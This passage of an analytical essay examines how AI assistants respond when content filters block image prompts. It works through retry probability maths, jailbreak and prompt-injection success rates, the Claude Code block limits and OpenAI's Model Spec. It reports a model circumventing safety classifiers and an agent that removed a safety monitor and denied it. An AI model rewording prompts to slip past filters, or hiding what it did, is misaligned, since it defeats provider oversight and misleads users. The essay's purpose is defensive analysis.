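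The argument fails if any part of it is false. If the block was a mistake, the picture was never forbidden, and rewording corrects the mistake or, at worst, changes the request needlessly. If every new version removes the forbidden content, the assistant is softening the request, however often it tries. If the filter returns the same result for every description of the same picture, retries waste time but let nothing through. If an output filter withholds the finished picture, the assistant has evaded the prompt filter, but the user doesn't receive the picture.

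Assistants sometimes try to get around checks while trying to help. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that, during monitored internal use, the company's model occasionally tried to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts were aimed at completing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. None of this concerned image filters in particular, but researchers who told language models to defeat image filters have found that the models can often do it.

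### The retry formula

Let p be the chance that the filter wrongly accepts one reworded version of a forbidden request. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks all n of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22.6% after five attempts and 40.1% after ten. Even a very accurate filter eventually fails, although its accuracy on each attempt stays the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that with a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400.

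Independence is a strong assumption. At the other extreme, the filter treats every version of a request the same way. It then accepts all versions of 5% of forbidden requests and no version of the rest, so the share that gets through stays at 5% after any number of attempts.

For a case between these extremes, suppose one forbidden request in ten has a 50% chance of getting through on each attempt and the others have none. The average chance on the first attempt is still 5%, but after ten attempts it is only about 10%, because the other nine never get through. If requests differ in how easily they get through, putting the average p into the formula overstates the effect of retrying.

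Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two text models in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, collecting 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings, some of which made the answers more random. In most settings, about 20% of single answers were harmful. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose with randomness, because more prompts went from almost no chance of a harmful answer to a small one. A filter's average error rate on first attempts therefore does not show how well it withstands retries, which also depends on how the errors are spread across requests.

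An assistant could also do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If the block message identifies what the filter objected to, each new version may have a higher chance of acceptance, p, than the one before. Real rewrites probably still lie between the extremes.

### Evidence on repeated attempts

No published experiment appears to measure how the chance of acceptance grows as a chat assistant rewords a blocked image prompt. The closest evidence comes from text filters and from attacks on AI agents.

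Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six filters that judge whether a language model's answer is safe. They had another model paraphrase each answer and kept only the paraphrases that it judged to have the same meaning. Depending on the filter, 36% to 75% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe had a paraphrase rated unsafe.

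This supports the claim that a filter's verdict can change when the meaning stays the same, and it suggests that blocks may be less stable than approvals. But the unsafe groups were probably small, since several percentages are round numbers such as 50% and 75%. The changes also don't show which verdict was right. In one example, a filter rated one polite refusal safe and another unsafe, so some reversals would have corrected a mistake.

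In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, attackers were more likely to succeed with more attempts. One benchmark used 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt success rate.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Success within several attempts | If attempts were independent |
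|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 57.5% of scenarios within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% of scenarios within 200 | 67.5% |

In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than they would have if the attempts were independent. The coding test of Opus 4.8 shows why. The success rate was 7% per attempt, but 17 of the 40 scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once in every scenario.

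Image filters may behave differently. An assistant's rewrites of one request probably resemble each other more than these attacks did, so a filter would be more likely to block them all or let them all through. But an assistant can also change every word of a description in seconds, which could make its rewrites less alike.

Grading mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts, so any measurement of retries has to allow for them. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a grader that wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes would report a success for about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if every attempt had failed. An experiment that let an assistant retry 50 times could therefore make an effective filter look weak.

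### A worked example

Retries also help people whose requests were blocked by mistake, so the effect on both groups matters. The numbers in this example are invented, except the output filter's recall.

In this example, a prompt filter has blocked 1,000 requests, of which 800 are permitted and 200 forbidden. The assistant rewords each request until the filter accepts it. Each rewrite of a permitted request has a 0.6 chance of acceptance. Each rewrite of a forbidden request has a 0.1 chance of getting through with its forbidden content unchanged, a 0.3 chance of getting through in a softened form, and a 0.6 chance of being blocked again. These chances stay the same on every try.

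| Tries allowed | Permitted requests served | Forbidden requests softened | Forbidden content past the prompt filter | Permitted requests still blocked | Forbidden requests still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 60 | 20 | 320 | 120 |
| 2 | 672 | 96 | 32 | 128 | 72 |
| 3 | 749 | 118 | 39 | 51 | 43 |
| 10 | 800 | 149 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

Allowing three tries instead of one serves about 269 more permitted requests and lets about 19 more forbidden ones past the prompt filter. With unlimited tries, nearly every request eventually gets through, and a quarter of the forbidden ones do so unchanged. The assistant will also have changed some permitted requests needlessly, which the table doesn't count.

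The first try lets through 24 permitted requests for every forbidden one, the second 16 and the third about 11. Permitted requests are more likely to pass on each try, so forbidden ones make up a growing share of those that remain, from 20% before the first try to 46% after the third. A second or third block is therefore evidence against the assistant's belief that the filter made a mistake.

An output filter would catch most of the forbidden pictures. If it had the 87.3% recall that OpenAI measured for the instant mode of Images 2.0, it would miss about 2.5 of the 20 pictures that get past the prompt filter in one try and about 5 of the 39 that get past it in three tries. If the assistant also retried whenever the output filter blocked a picture, the 5 would rise to about 5.5.

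That recall is slightly too favourable for this purpose because OpenAI calculated it over all violating images, including those whose prompts the prompt filter would have stopped. Among the 156 images whose prompts that filter would have accepted, the output filter caught 129, or 82.7%. At that rate, it would miss about 3.5 pictures after one try and 6.8 after three. OpenAI's test did not involve retries, so neither rate necessarily applies to prompts that an assistant has reworded after a block.

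The result depends heavily on which requests are being blocked. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 requests are permitted and 800 forbidden, with everything else unchanged. Three tries then serve 187 permitted requests and let forbidden content past the prompt filter 157 times. The second try serves 48 permitted requests and lets 48 forbidden ones through, while the third serves 19 and lets 29 through. A retry policy that is sensible behind an overcautious filter can therefore be reckless behind an accurate one, and assistants usually don't know which kind they are dealing with.

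### The retry in DALL·E 3

A second attempt can make a system safer. DALL·E 3's automatic retry steered the new picture away from what the output filter had flagged, so the picture was less likely to break the policy. An assistant's rewording, however, may make a request more likely to be accepted without making the picture any safer.

OpenAI reported a 0.7% rate of accidentally suggestive pictures for the whole launch version, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the retry. OpenAI planned to experiment with the thresholds to keep this risk low without reducing picture quality, since steering away from too much content could spoil harmless images.

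The kind of prompt matters as much as the steering. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an output filter catches 90% of violating images and the system makes one plain retry after each block. For an innocent prompt that produces a violating image 10% of the time, the retry raises the chance that one gets through from 1% to 1.09%. For a forbidden prompt that produces one 90% of the time, the chance rises from 9% to 16.3%. Retrying the innocent prompt adds little risk because the new image will probably be acceptable, whereas retrying the forbidden prompt will probably produce another violating image, which the filter could miss.

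In DALL·E 3, the same classifier steered the second attempt and checked the images. If it failed to detect some kind of suggestive image, the second attempt could in principle produce an image of that kind, and the filter would let it through. OpenAI did not report a test of this.

### Limits on the number of attempts

The simplest safeguard is a cap on retries. For image assistants this is a proposal, because OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 does not mention a cap, though some company may have one that it hasn't published.

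Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a cap on blocked actions in its auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks potentially risky actions before the agent carries them out. When the classifier blocks one, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) confirms these limits.

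Anthropic allows some retries because the classifier makes mistakes. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's staff. Long tasks would often fail if each of those blocks ended the session, but a retry usually lets Claude find another way to proceed.

The classifier also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. If an agent made three independent attempts at an action with that miss rate, at least one would get through 43% of the time. A cap on retries limits this increase, but it doesn't lower the miss rate on the first attempt.

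In the worked example, reducing the limit from three tries to two would deny 77 permitted requests and keep about seven forbidden ones from getting past the prompt filter. The output filter would have missed about one of those seven. A provider might decide that stopping pictures of protected cartoon characters doesn't justify denying that many permitted requests. Allowing no retries would be reasonable for sexual images of children. A limit that varies by category would handle both cases, provided the filter reports which category triggered the block.

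A limit of three blocks in a row is easy to avoid if a harmless request in between resets the count, which is a reason to limit the total number of blocks as well. If the limit applies only within one conversation, the count also resets when a new conversation starts. The developer whose game used GPT to rephrase blocked descriptions ran that loop outside any chat assistant, so only a limit enforced by the image service could have stopped it.

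Leaving the decision to a person works less well for images than for code, and it has limits even for code. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no reason to want the dangerous command, but someone who has asked for a forbidden picture may be glad to approve another attempt. The policy also often protects a third person who isn't in the conversation.

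### Telling the filter about earlier attempts

A prompt filter could receive the new version together with the user's original request and the prompts it has already blocked. "Red liquid" may look harmless alone, but not beside a blocked prompt that asked for blood in the same scene. The filter could then check whether the rewording removed what caused the block. This would make it more likely to give every attempt the same decision, which would move the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through from 40.1% back towards 5%.

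For image filters, this too is a proposal. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 does not mention giving the monitor the user's original request or a record of earlier blocks.

For comparison, the classifier in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. In tests, adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at catching when the agent had overstepped. When the classifier received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

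An image filter designed the same way would receive the user's words and all the image prompts, but not the assistant's assurances that the request is harmless. The user's words deserve more suspicion here, since a user who wants a forbidden picture can invent a context. They would still help the filter recognise a detail the assistant added itself, such as an artist's name the user never mentioned.

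A filter that remembers earlier blocks can also prolong a mistake. If the first block was wrong, a filter that treats it as evidence may reject every later version, including a good repair. Something similar may have happened in DeVilling's test, where ChatGPT refused nearly all harmless requests after one about a watermark. A provider could reduce this risk by recording the reason for each block and having the filter reconsider that reason, instead of counting the block against the user. The filter would also need to let softened versions through, or the assistant could never turn a forbidden request into a permitted one.

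Training can make a filter less sensitive to wording without giving it a record of earlier requests. Pinneri and Louizos trained filters to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. For the larger version of the filter LLaMA Guard, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

Using the plain average of the scores as the training target made the filters very consistent, apparently by making them rate almost everything safer, but their accuracy fell. Even the better method had mixed results on unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. LLaMA Guard changed fewer of its confident "unsafe" verdicts, but more of its confident "safe" ones. Nobody has shown that the method works for image prompts, although the same kind of training could be applied to them.

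### Checking the picture and reviewing repeated blocks

Output filters are the best documented of these safeguards, but the retry formula still applies to them if the assistant keeps trying after a block. An output filter with 87.3% recall misses 12.7% of violating images. If an assistant produced five such images and the misses were independent, there would be a 49% chance of at least one getting through. Unlimited retries are therefore especially risky after an output filter blocks an image, unless the next attempt changes what the generator draws.

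Providers can also review repeated blocks afterward. Microsoft's *abuse monitoring* describes this process for customers who use OpenAI's models through Azure. The system scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether repetition suggests intent. Automated reviewers, and in some cases Microsoft employees, then examine the flagged material. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem. It may suspend access if the abuse is severe or continues. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to be exempt from human review.

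Anthropic points out that misuse is easier to find when attackers need many attempts. But a provider that looks for frequent blocks will miss an assistant that succeeds on its second try, because the filter blocked it only once. To find such cases, the provider would have to examine some of the pictures that got through shortly after a block. Microsoft does not describe such a check.

Automatic retries also distort the count of a user's attempts. If an assistant makes three attempts for each request, a user who asked once for a stained glass rose could appear in the record as someone who tried three times to get a forbidden picture. If the record marked whether the user or the assistant wrote each version, reviewers could tell which of them had kept trying. Microsoft's description mentions no such marker, and a company that suspends accounts for repeated attempts has good reason to add one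 before it lets an assistant retry by itself.

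## What a block requires of the assistant

Caps and records restrain an assistant from outside, but what it should do on its own after a block depends on how it interprets the block. It could treat the block as a technical error to work around, as evidence that the request may be forbidden, or as a decision by the provider that it has to follow.

### A block as a technical error

The case for treating a block as an error is that a filter can block images that the policy it enforces allows. When a filter blocks a request for a picture of a stained glass rose, the user wants the picture and the provider has no objection to it. An assistant that rewords the prompt to pass the filter while keeping the same picture is doing what both would probably ask for if they knew about the mistake. An output filter may still check the picture, so the assistant isn't working unsupervised.

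Some image requests fail for reasons unrelated to what the picture would show, such as an overloaded server or a prompt over the length limit. In those cases, the assistant can wait or shorten the text. It therefore first has to determine whether a filter was involved, which can be difficult when the error message is vague.

When a filter correctly blocks a request, it may still accept a reworded prompt for a picture that is just as forbidden. An assistant that treated every block as a mistake would reword forbidden requests as readily as permitted ones, and the filter would stop only those for which the assistant couldn't find an accepted wording.

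### A block as evidence

An assistant can also treat the filter's verdict as a second opinion that may be right or wrong. The best argument for this approach is that it lets the assistant respond differently to a blocked request for an image of a rose and one for an image of a massacre, without a separate rule for each.

Let q be the probability, before the block, that the request is forbidden. A block multiplies the odds, q/(1 − q), by r/b, where r and b are again the shares of forbidden and permitted requests that the filter blocks. With the earlier illustrative figures of 90% and 0.4%, r/b is 225. An assistant that was 99.9% sure a request was permitted should now put the chance that it is forbidden at about 18%. For the rose, that chance might be one in a million before the block and only about one in 4,400 after it.

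A block is weaker evidence that a request is forbidden when the filter often blocks permitted requests. In OpenAI's 2025 tests with outside testers' prompts, the filters alone blocked 8.3% of permitted requests for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. With that figure, r/b falls to about 11, so a battle scene with a 0.1% chance of being forbidden before a block has about a 1.1% chance after it. The testers' prompts were unusually hard to judge, so a block on a teacher's ordinary request for a drawing is probably stronger evidence.

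How sure the assistant needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let q′ be the probability after the block, B the benefit of a permitted picture and H the harm of a forbidden one. If we ignore the output filter and assume the new prompt will pass unchanged in content, rewording does more good than harm on average only if

q′ < B/(B + H).

If the harm is ten times the benefit, the limit is about 9%. The battle scene, at 1.1%, is below it. If the filter's mistakes on the two versions were independent, a second block would raise the chance to about 10.5%, and the assistant should stop. In practice, similar prompts often trigger the same mistake, so a second block is weaker evidence than this. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the limit is 0.1%, and the assistant can tolerate almost no uncertainty.

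The assistant should therefore check the request against the policy again. If it is still confident that the policy allows the request, it can reword it. Otherwise, it should ask the user, soften the request or stop.

The result depends mostly on the assistant's confidence before the block, which a dishonest user can raise with a convincing story. Someone also has to choose values for B and H. OpenAI already made such a choice when it tuned its photograph classifier towards caution, so an assistant that repeats the calculation after each block replaces the company's values with its own.

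### A block as the provider's decision

A provider runs a filter separately from the assistant because the assistant may misjudge a request or a user may persuade it to comply. If the assistant can set aside a block whenever it is confident, the filter gives little protection when the assistant is confidently wrong, which is when the provider most needs it.

Suppose an accounts department rejects an employee's claim for a business dinner. Even if the employee is right that the claim is valid, they can ask for a review but can't resubmit the dinner as office supplies. On this view, when a filter blocks a request, the assistant should stop and tell the user. It can then offer a different picture or point to a way of contesting the block, if the provider has one.

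The most sensible interpretation of a block is that it forbids the picture the prompt describes. If it forbade only the rejected text, the assistant could get around it with any synonym and would be back to treating the block as an error. If it forbade the whole subject, the teacher couldn't have any medieval battle, however mild. When the block covers the picture, softening the prompt respects it because the assistant gives up the rejected picture, while evasion defies it by still trying to produce that picture.

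The main objection to treating every block as final is that it prevents the assistant from rewording requests that were blocked by mistake. A user who wanted a stained glass rose gets nothing, although the policy allows the image, and few image tools let users appeal a blocked prompt.

Providers don't always intend a block to be final. OpenAI built its own retry into DALL·E 3, and Anthropic tells Claude Code to look for a safer approach after a blocked action. Both companies decided what could follow a block. When a provider hasn't done so, the assistant has to rely on more general rules.

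### The order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The newest version, the eighth, dates from 29 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares it with the August version. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

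The October 2025 version, from OpenAI (2025), gives the full order, with the highest authority first:

1. Root rules come from the Spec itself and the detailed policies it contains. Nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by user, for example by age.
3. Developers give instructions for the applications they build.
4. Users give instructions in the conversation.
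5. Guidelines are defaults that the context can override without anyone saying so.
6. Tool outputs, quoted text, images and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

A filter's message has the lowest authority because of its form. OpenAI gives image generation as an example of a tool, and whatever a tool returns enters the conversation as a tool message. The assistant should ignore instructions in such a message unless a higher-level instruction gives them authority. This rule is sensible because a stranger could otherwise command the assistant by putting instructions in a web page or forging an error message.

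But a message can report a decision that has more authority than the message itself. A court order is binding even though the postman who delivers it has no power to evict a tenant. If OpenAI's filter blocks a prompt under OpenAI's policy, the decision comes from OpenAI, which also writes the root and system rules. The assistant can treat the message as a report of that decision without giving the tool any right to issue orders.

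The case is less clear when a developer connects an OpenAI model to another company's generator. That company has no place in OpenAI's hierarchy, but the developer has probably agreed to its terms, so the assistant would have to consider whether the developer would want those terms respected.

OpenAI qualified the rule on tools in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This doesn't help much with blocks, because a user who wants a forbidden picture doesn't intend to let a filter stop it, and the filter's output would then lack that authority.

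The hierarchy determines what users and developers can authorise. A developer can tell the model to retry failed calls, and a user can tell it to fix the prompt and stop asking questions. These instructions can justify further attempts at a permitted picture, but they cannot override OpenAI's rules on what a picture may show.

### Safeguards and partial help in the Spec

The published order of authority contains no rule for a blocked image prompt, and neither OpenAI nor press reports mention one among the changes in the October 2026 revision. A blocked prompt therefore appears to be a situation that the models' instructions don't explicitly address. In such situations, OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it wants models to use good judgement while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

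Mowshowitz reports that the Spec has a new note saying the assistant, which it now calls GPT, should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An image request is a kind of delegation, since the assistant describes a scene and the generator draws it. If the policy forbids the scene, the assistant can't get around the rule by describing it in gentler words. The note covers this kind of evasion well, but it is less clear that it covers the rose, which the policy doesn't restrict and only a faulty check blocks.

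The other addition is a root-level principle on human oversight. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT must not hide or falsify relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly, and should raise objections to authorised decisions through proper channels where they exist. The principle is mainly about people's ability to correct or shut down AI systems, and reading it as a rule about image moderation would be a stretch. But a prompt filter does monitor what the assistant writes, so an assistant that chooses words to make the filter overlook a forbidden wound is evading monitoring in the ordinary sense. Changing "wide shot" to "wide view" hides nothing in the scene and gives the filter a better description of it.

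Under the 2025 text, an assistant that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly, then follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. An image of the battle without the wounded would be acceptable partial help for the teacher, as long as the assistant said that they were missing. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026.

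The October version also discourages silent decisions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, reports that in unclear, sensitive or costly cases the model should disclose its assumption or ask. In one example from the Spec, an automatic bill-paying agent checks with the user when the bank details have changed. The same reasoning applies when an assistant replaces the content of a picture. Less is at stake, but in both cases the assistant is about to do something other than what the user approved.

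These are aims, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them, as *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also notes. In tests of compliance with the Spec, OpenAI scored GPT-4o at 72%, GPT-5 Thinking at 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. The tests cover the Spec's full range of goals, so the scores don't measure how often a model responds properly to a block.

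Anthropic has addressed the situation more directly, though not for image filters. Claude Code includes an instruction not to work around a block, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, discusses obstacles such as a failed test or a denied permission. The constitution warns Claude against concluding too easily that a safeguard doesn't apply, and says it is much better to report that the task can't be done as specified than to subvert the safeguard. It also treats delivering a weaker result without saying so as a form of dishonesty, though it doesn't require Claude to give its reasons for declining. Google does not appear to have published an equivalent rule for Gemini.

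### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's short paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an earlier case in computer security of a program misusing its authority while serving a user. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The program was a compiler, which translates code that people write into code a machine can run. Users could name a file for it to store debugging information in. The compiler also stored statistics about its own use in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user, who could not overwrite the billing file directly, named it as the file for the debugging information. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

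Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed the user's authority to write the user's files and its own to write the statistics, but it couldn't specify which one it was using. Hardy favoured using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user could then give the compiler a capability for a debugging file, but not for the billing file, because the user wouldn't have one.

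An assistant is in a similar position if a filter is less strict with its prompts than with a user's. A provider might loosen the filter for its own assistant's prompts, on the theory that the assistant has already refused the worst requests. No provider has documented doing this for images. Even without such a setting, a fluent, neutral paraphrase may look more innocent than the user's own sentence. The user then benefits from the assistant's standing, much as the Tymshare user benefited from the compiler's.

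The comparison works best when permission depends on who is asking. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users under 18. Suppose a 15-year-old asks for a picture that only adults may have, and the filter checks the assistant's prompt under the adult rules. The assistant has used an adult's permission for a child, without anyone having to disguise the request. The system can attach the user's age group to the image prompt so that the filter applies the right rules, which is close to Hardy's remedy.

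The idea doesn't fit most forbidden pictures well, though. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to the billing directory, and the operating system checked that permission correctly. An assistant has no permission to produce a picture that the policy forbids to everyone, so if its prompt gets through, the filter has misjudged the content. The user may also need only the assistant's skill at writing, not its authority, since a developer who calls the generator directly could send the same words.

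After a block, an assistant also has information that Hardy's compiler lacked. The compiler received a file name, with nothing to indicate a problem. The assistant can read the request, has some information about the policy and has just learned that a check rejected its text. It may be an innocent intermediary before the block, but if it then rewords a forbidden scene without checking the policy again, it does so after a warning.

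### Telling the user

An assistant could tell the user that a filter blocked the request, what the assistant changed in response, and the reason for the block. The case for disclosing the block and the changes is much stronger than the case for giving a detailed reason.

A teacher who doesn't know that the assistant took out the blood may print the picture as it is. If the assistant mentions the block, the teacher can ask for another version, try a different tool or complain. The user may also have to answer for the assistant's attempts, because OpenAI blocks some prompts that look like efforts to circumvent its policies. A user who was never told about the retries would find it hard to defend against that suspicion.

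If the new wording doesn't change the picture, a short note afterwards should be enough. Asking first every time would annoy people like the forum user who wondered why ChatGPT didn't just replace the troublesome words. If the picture would change, the assistant should ask before it sends the new prompt, since only the user knows whether the wounded soldiers matter. The user's consent can't make a forbidden picture permissible, because a user can't waive a rule that protects someone else.

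Explaining in detail why a filter blocked a request is risky because someone who wants a forbidden picture could use the explanation to adjust the next attempt. Withholding the details gives limited protection, since users can learn something from seeing which requests fail, but that does not justify disclosing the rest. The Spec's 2025 text allows this caution by making the duty to be explicit about an unfulfilled instruction subject to a separate rule on privileged information.

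In most cases, the assistant can be honest without helping anyone probe the filter. "A filter stopped the first version, so I left out the wounded soldiers" describes the picture, and the user can already see that the soldiers are missing. The assistant doesn't need to name the word it suspects or speculate about the filter's thresholds. Often it doesn't know the reason for the block, and saying so would be more useful than the series of guesses ChatGPT gave the user with the colouring book. For sexual images of children, a provider may reasonably want the assistant to say only that it will not make the picture.

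Assistants may not report blocks reliably. As Constantin notes, OpenAI said in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This shows that an agent can give a false account of its own work, though we can't infer from one incident how often ChatGPT conceals that a picture was blocked.

A provider that wants users to know about blocks could have the image service show a notice beside the finished picture, saying that a filter stopped an earlier attempt. Users then wouldn't have to depend on the assistant to tell them.

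### The battle drawing and the forbidden close-up

Suppose a filter blocks the teacher's request for a drawing of a battle and, in another conversation, a request for a photorealistic close-up of mutilated soldiers, which the policy clearly forbids. In each case, the assistant's next step depends on how it treats the block.

| The assistant treats the block as | Battle drawing | Forbidden close-up |
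|---|---|---|
| A technical error | Rewords until the filter accepts, perhaps losing details on the way | Rewords in the same way, and evades the filter if the scene survives |
| Evidence | Checks the policy, rewords once, tells the teacher, and asks after a second block | Checks the policy, recognises its mistake, and stops or offers a permitted picture |
| The provider's decision | Stops, tells the teacher, and offers a different picture or a way to complain | Stops, tells the user, and may offer a permitted picture |

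For the close-up, treating the block as evidence or as a decision leads to nearly the same result. Only an assistant that treats the block as a technical error goes wrong, because nothing prompts it to reconsider whether it should have sent the request. That failure is serious enough to rule out this approach for anything a content filter has stopped, even though it would often serve the teacher well.

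The battle drawing is a harder case. An assistant that treats every block as final denies the teacher a picture that the policy allows. Weighing the evidence will probably get the teacher the picture, but an assistant that does this will sometimes override a correct block. Which risk is worse depends on the subject. For a drawn battle, the request itself makes it fairly clear whether the picture complies, and a drawing that turns out slightly too bloody does limited harm. If the provider has not ruled it out, it seems reasonable for the assistant to reword the request once and tell the teacher it has done so.

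If the filter blocks an edit to a photograph of someone who may be a child, the assistant should treat the block as final, even if it thinks the person looks like an adult. The classifier is deliberately cautious, and the rule protects someone outside the conversation. The user's assurance that the subject is 19 is very weak evidence.

A provider could remove much of this guesswork by including an instruction with each block. Google already returns codes that identify the category of violation. Another field could specify whether the assistant may reword the prompt, must ask the user first, or must stop. OpenAI would also need to give that field authority in the Spec, since by default its models should ignore instructions in a tool's output.
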